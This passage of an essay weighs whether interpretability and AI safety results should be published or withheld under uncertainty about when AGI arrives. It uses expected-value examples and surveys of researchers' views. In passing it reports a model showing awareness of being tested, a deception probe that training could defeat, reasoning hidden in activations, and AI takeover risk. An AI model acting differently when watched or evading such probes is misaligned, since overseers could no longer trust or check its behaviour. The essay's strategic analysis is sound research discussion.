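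A closed network would also take time to build. If AGI is two years away and the network takes a year to set up, it can protect research only in the second year. One commenter on Soares's post imagined confidentiality agreements, shared lists of trusted people, common security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these would slow research. In a similar discussion, someone asked an advocate of secrecy for examples of closed networks that had worked. The advocate had none and, lacking better ideas, mostly had a single research group in mind.

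Some of the necessary contacts already exist. Sharkey wrote a 2025 list of open problems with colleagues from more than a dozen organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. One of them was Lucius Bushnaq, who had called for norms of secrecy two years earlier. But sharing a list of unsolved problems in public requires much less trust than sharing a solution in private. Some of these researchers also work for companies that build frontier models, so they would be promising not to do something their employers do routinely.

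Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers stop sharing their work, the lead may pass to people who share everything and believe that capability progress will solve alignment by itself. This would matter most if AGI is far off, because those people would have years to pull ahead.

### How long the benefits of openness take

Richard Ngo, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good and put its risks far down the list of things to worry about. A commenter on the post argued that publishing should speed up interpretability by a much larger percentage than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. This argument holds if readers apply a finding to whatever they already study, but not if thousands of engineers can put the finding straight into their models.

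Feedback is the fastest benefit of publishing. Readers can find an error within weeks, and Hobbhahn and Chan noted that researchers also check and explain their work more carefully when they know others will read it. Sharing work only within a trusted circle provides some of the same benefit. Other safety teams can reuse a simple method within months.

Nanda wants a large, thriving field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and he accepts that "do no harm" is too high a standard for it. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that academics will publish something anyway, so it is better to draw them towards alignment. But field-building takes years. A student who reads a paper today may need several years to produce useful work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective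 altruism community, from which many safety researchers come, at 10–25% a year. A field growing at that rate doubles in three to seven years.

Tools also improve slowly. One commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability software to cars and to PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, which became good because thousands of people used it, complained about it and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

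If openness brings AGI forward, it needs large benefits to make up for the lost time. Suppose AGI is 60 months away and openness brings it forward to month 54. Safety researchers lose six months of ordinary work. If the tools become good at month 30, researchers must work 25% faster for the remaining 24 months to make up the loss. If AGI is two years away, it arrives before the tools are good, so researchers lose time without getting any speedup.

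The slowest benefit would be a change in the kind of AI that companies build. Companies drop features that don't make money. For example, if a model performed slightly better by reasoning in its activations instead of in written words, companies would probably switch, and people could no longer read its reasoning. Some people in these debates therefore hope that interpretability will improve capabilities, so that companies have a commercial reason to keep their systems understandable.

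For this to work, someone has to design such a system, show that it works at full scale, and persuade competitors to copy it. That would probably take longer than the two years between the induction-heads paper and the release of Jamba. Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use. Another commenter pointed out that people could build an AGI from well-understood parts and still not understand it. The hope also depends on a capability gain, so the result that makes AI easier to understand would also bring AGI closer.

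### Publication can't be undone

Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default because nobody can retract a published idea. Even if an author deletes every copy of a post, someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. A researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later, so uncertainty about when AGI will arrive gives her a reason to wait if she expects to learn something in the meantime.

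With the earlier probabilities of 0.40 for AGI in 24 months, 0.35 for 60 and 0.25 for 120, publishing Result A today scores −5.3 on average. If the discoverer instead waits a year and then learns the true date, her average rises to 0.35 × 14, or +4.9. If AGI was 24 months away, only 12 are left and the result is useless, so it scores 0. If it was 60 months away, 48 are left and publishing scores +14. If it was 120 months away, she keeps the result to herself, which also scores 0.

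Result B scores +6.7 if she publishes today. If she waits and learns the date, she publishes only in the ten-year case and averages +9.8. If she waits and learns nothing, she can still publish, but the average falls to +4.5. Waiting is worthwhile only if she has at least a 41% chance of learning the date within the year. This assumes nobody else publishes the result in the meantime.

Toby Ord thinks the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is very unlikely to clear up until it is upon us. If he is right, waiting seldom helps with a result like B. It is still the right choice for Result A, because publishing A without knowing the date does harm on average. But waiting can be irreversible too. In the two-year case, a year's delay permanently destroys all of Result A's benefit.

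### What companies publish and withhold

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a good deal about detection, including the designs of their misuse probes and how often the probes failed. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire argues publicly for its approach to training, but it presumably has commercial reasons to keep some methods private.

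Companies share much less of the material that researchers study. Nanda's team thinks Anthropic's exploratory work has succeeded partly because Anthropic has early access to the internals of new models and to proprietary data, such as transcripts from reinforcement learning. His team read training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of being tested, as well as odd outbursts of apparent frustration. Google DeepMind's safety report on the model discussed this only briefly. The leading developers also say little about their architectures.

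This differs from the secrecy Soares proposed. When a frontier company keeps a finding to itself, its own engineers can still use it, perhaps sooner than anyone could have used a published paper, while safety researchers elsewhere can't. For a result that both groups could use, this may be worse than publishing it or sharing it within a closed network, particularly if AGI is near and the company is in the lead.

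Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how independent Anthropic's interpretability team was. One guessed that it was under substantial pressure to produce insights that would help capabilities, while another guessed that it chose its research directions with almost complete autonomy. Even a fully autonomous team works at the same company as the engineers who build the models, so its members can't easily keep a result from them.

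### Which timelines to plan for

Several writers in 2026 advised people to give extra weight to the AGI dates at which their work would matter most. *Timelines to what* proposes estimating how many of the important decisions about AI fall in each period, multiplying by the leverage a person would have then, and rescaling the answers to add up to 100%:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Adjusted share |
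|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The first column of percentages is a rough view that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. The leverage figures are adapted from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be totally wrong. The outcome depends on these figures, because with equal leverage in every period, the years after 2036 would count most.

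Safety work arguably has more leverage if AGI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem now and today's researchers have a fair idea which companies and methods would produce an early AGI. A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* added that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful, and does little harm, if timelines turn out to be long.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs these points against the advantages of a longer wait, such as more senior researchers and time for work that has to happen in sequence. He also shows that the answer depends on how dangerous a person thinks AGI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk probably lies in unusually short timelines, so people should prepare for those. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity's best chances probably lie in long timelines, so people should invest in those. Delaney leans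 towards short timelines and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast.

MacAskill and Taylor are more sceptical in a note for Forethought that they describe as rough. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. In their analysis, the value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. They estimate that this future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition in 2027 is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may manage this, but funders probably can't, because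 large sums take time to spend well.

Long projects may keep some value even if AGI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand an unfinished agenda to AI systems that do research. Without that agenda, the systems would have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

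Publishing an interpretability result with the wrong date in mind can do harm, whereas most of this advice treats effort aimed at the wrong date as wasted, or nearly so. Suppose the discoverer triples the weight of the two-year case and leaves the other two weights unchanged. Result A's average rises from −5.3 to +2.4, and Result B's falls from +6.7 to −1.2, so she would now publish A and withhold B. If AGI is ten years away, publishing A causes a loss of 46 points and withholding B gives up a gain of 50.

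The claim that short-timeline work does little damage if timelines are long therefore does not hold for Result A. Another commenter on Ord's essay doubted the claim, arguing that AI companies already use the possibility of early AGI to justify pushing the frontier forward.

Delaney observes that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is easier than the reverse. This is true of how a researcher spends her time, which supports giving short timelines extra weight when she chooses a project, but it isn't true of a result she has already published. A reader of Delaney's post suggested scoring each type of work against each timeline to find the types that do well in all of them. Of the six results in the first table, the deception probe comes closest to meeting that standard, provided developers don't train their models against it.
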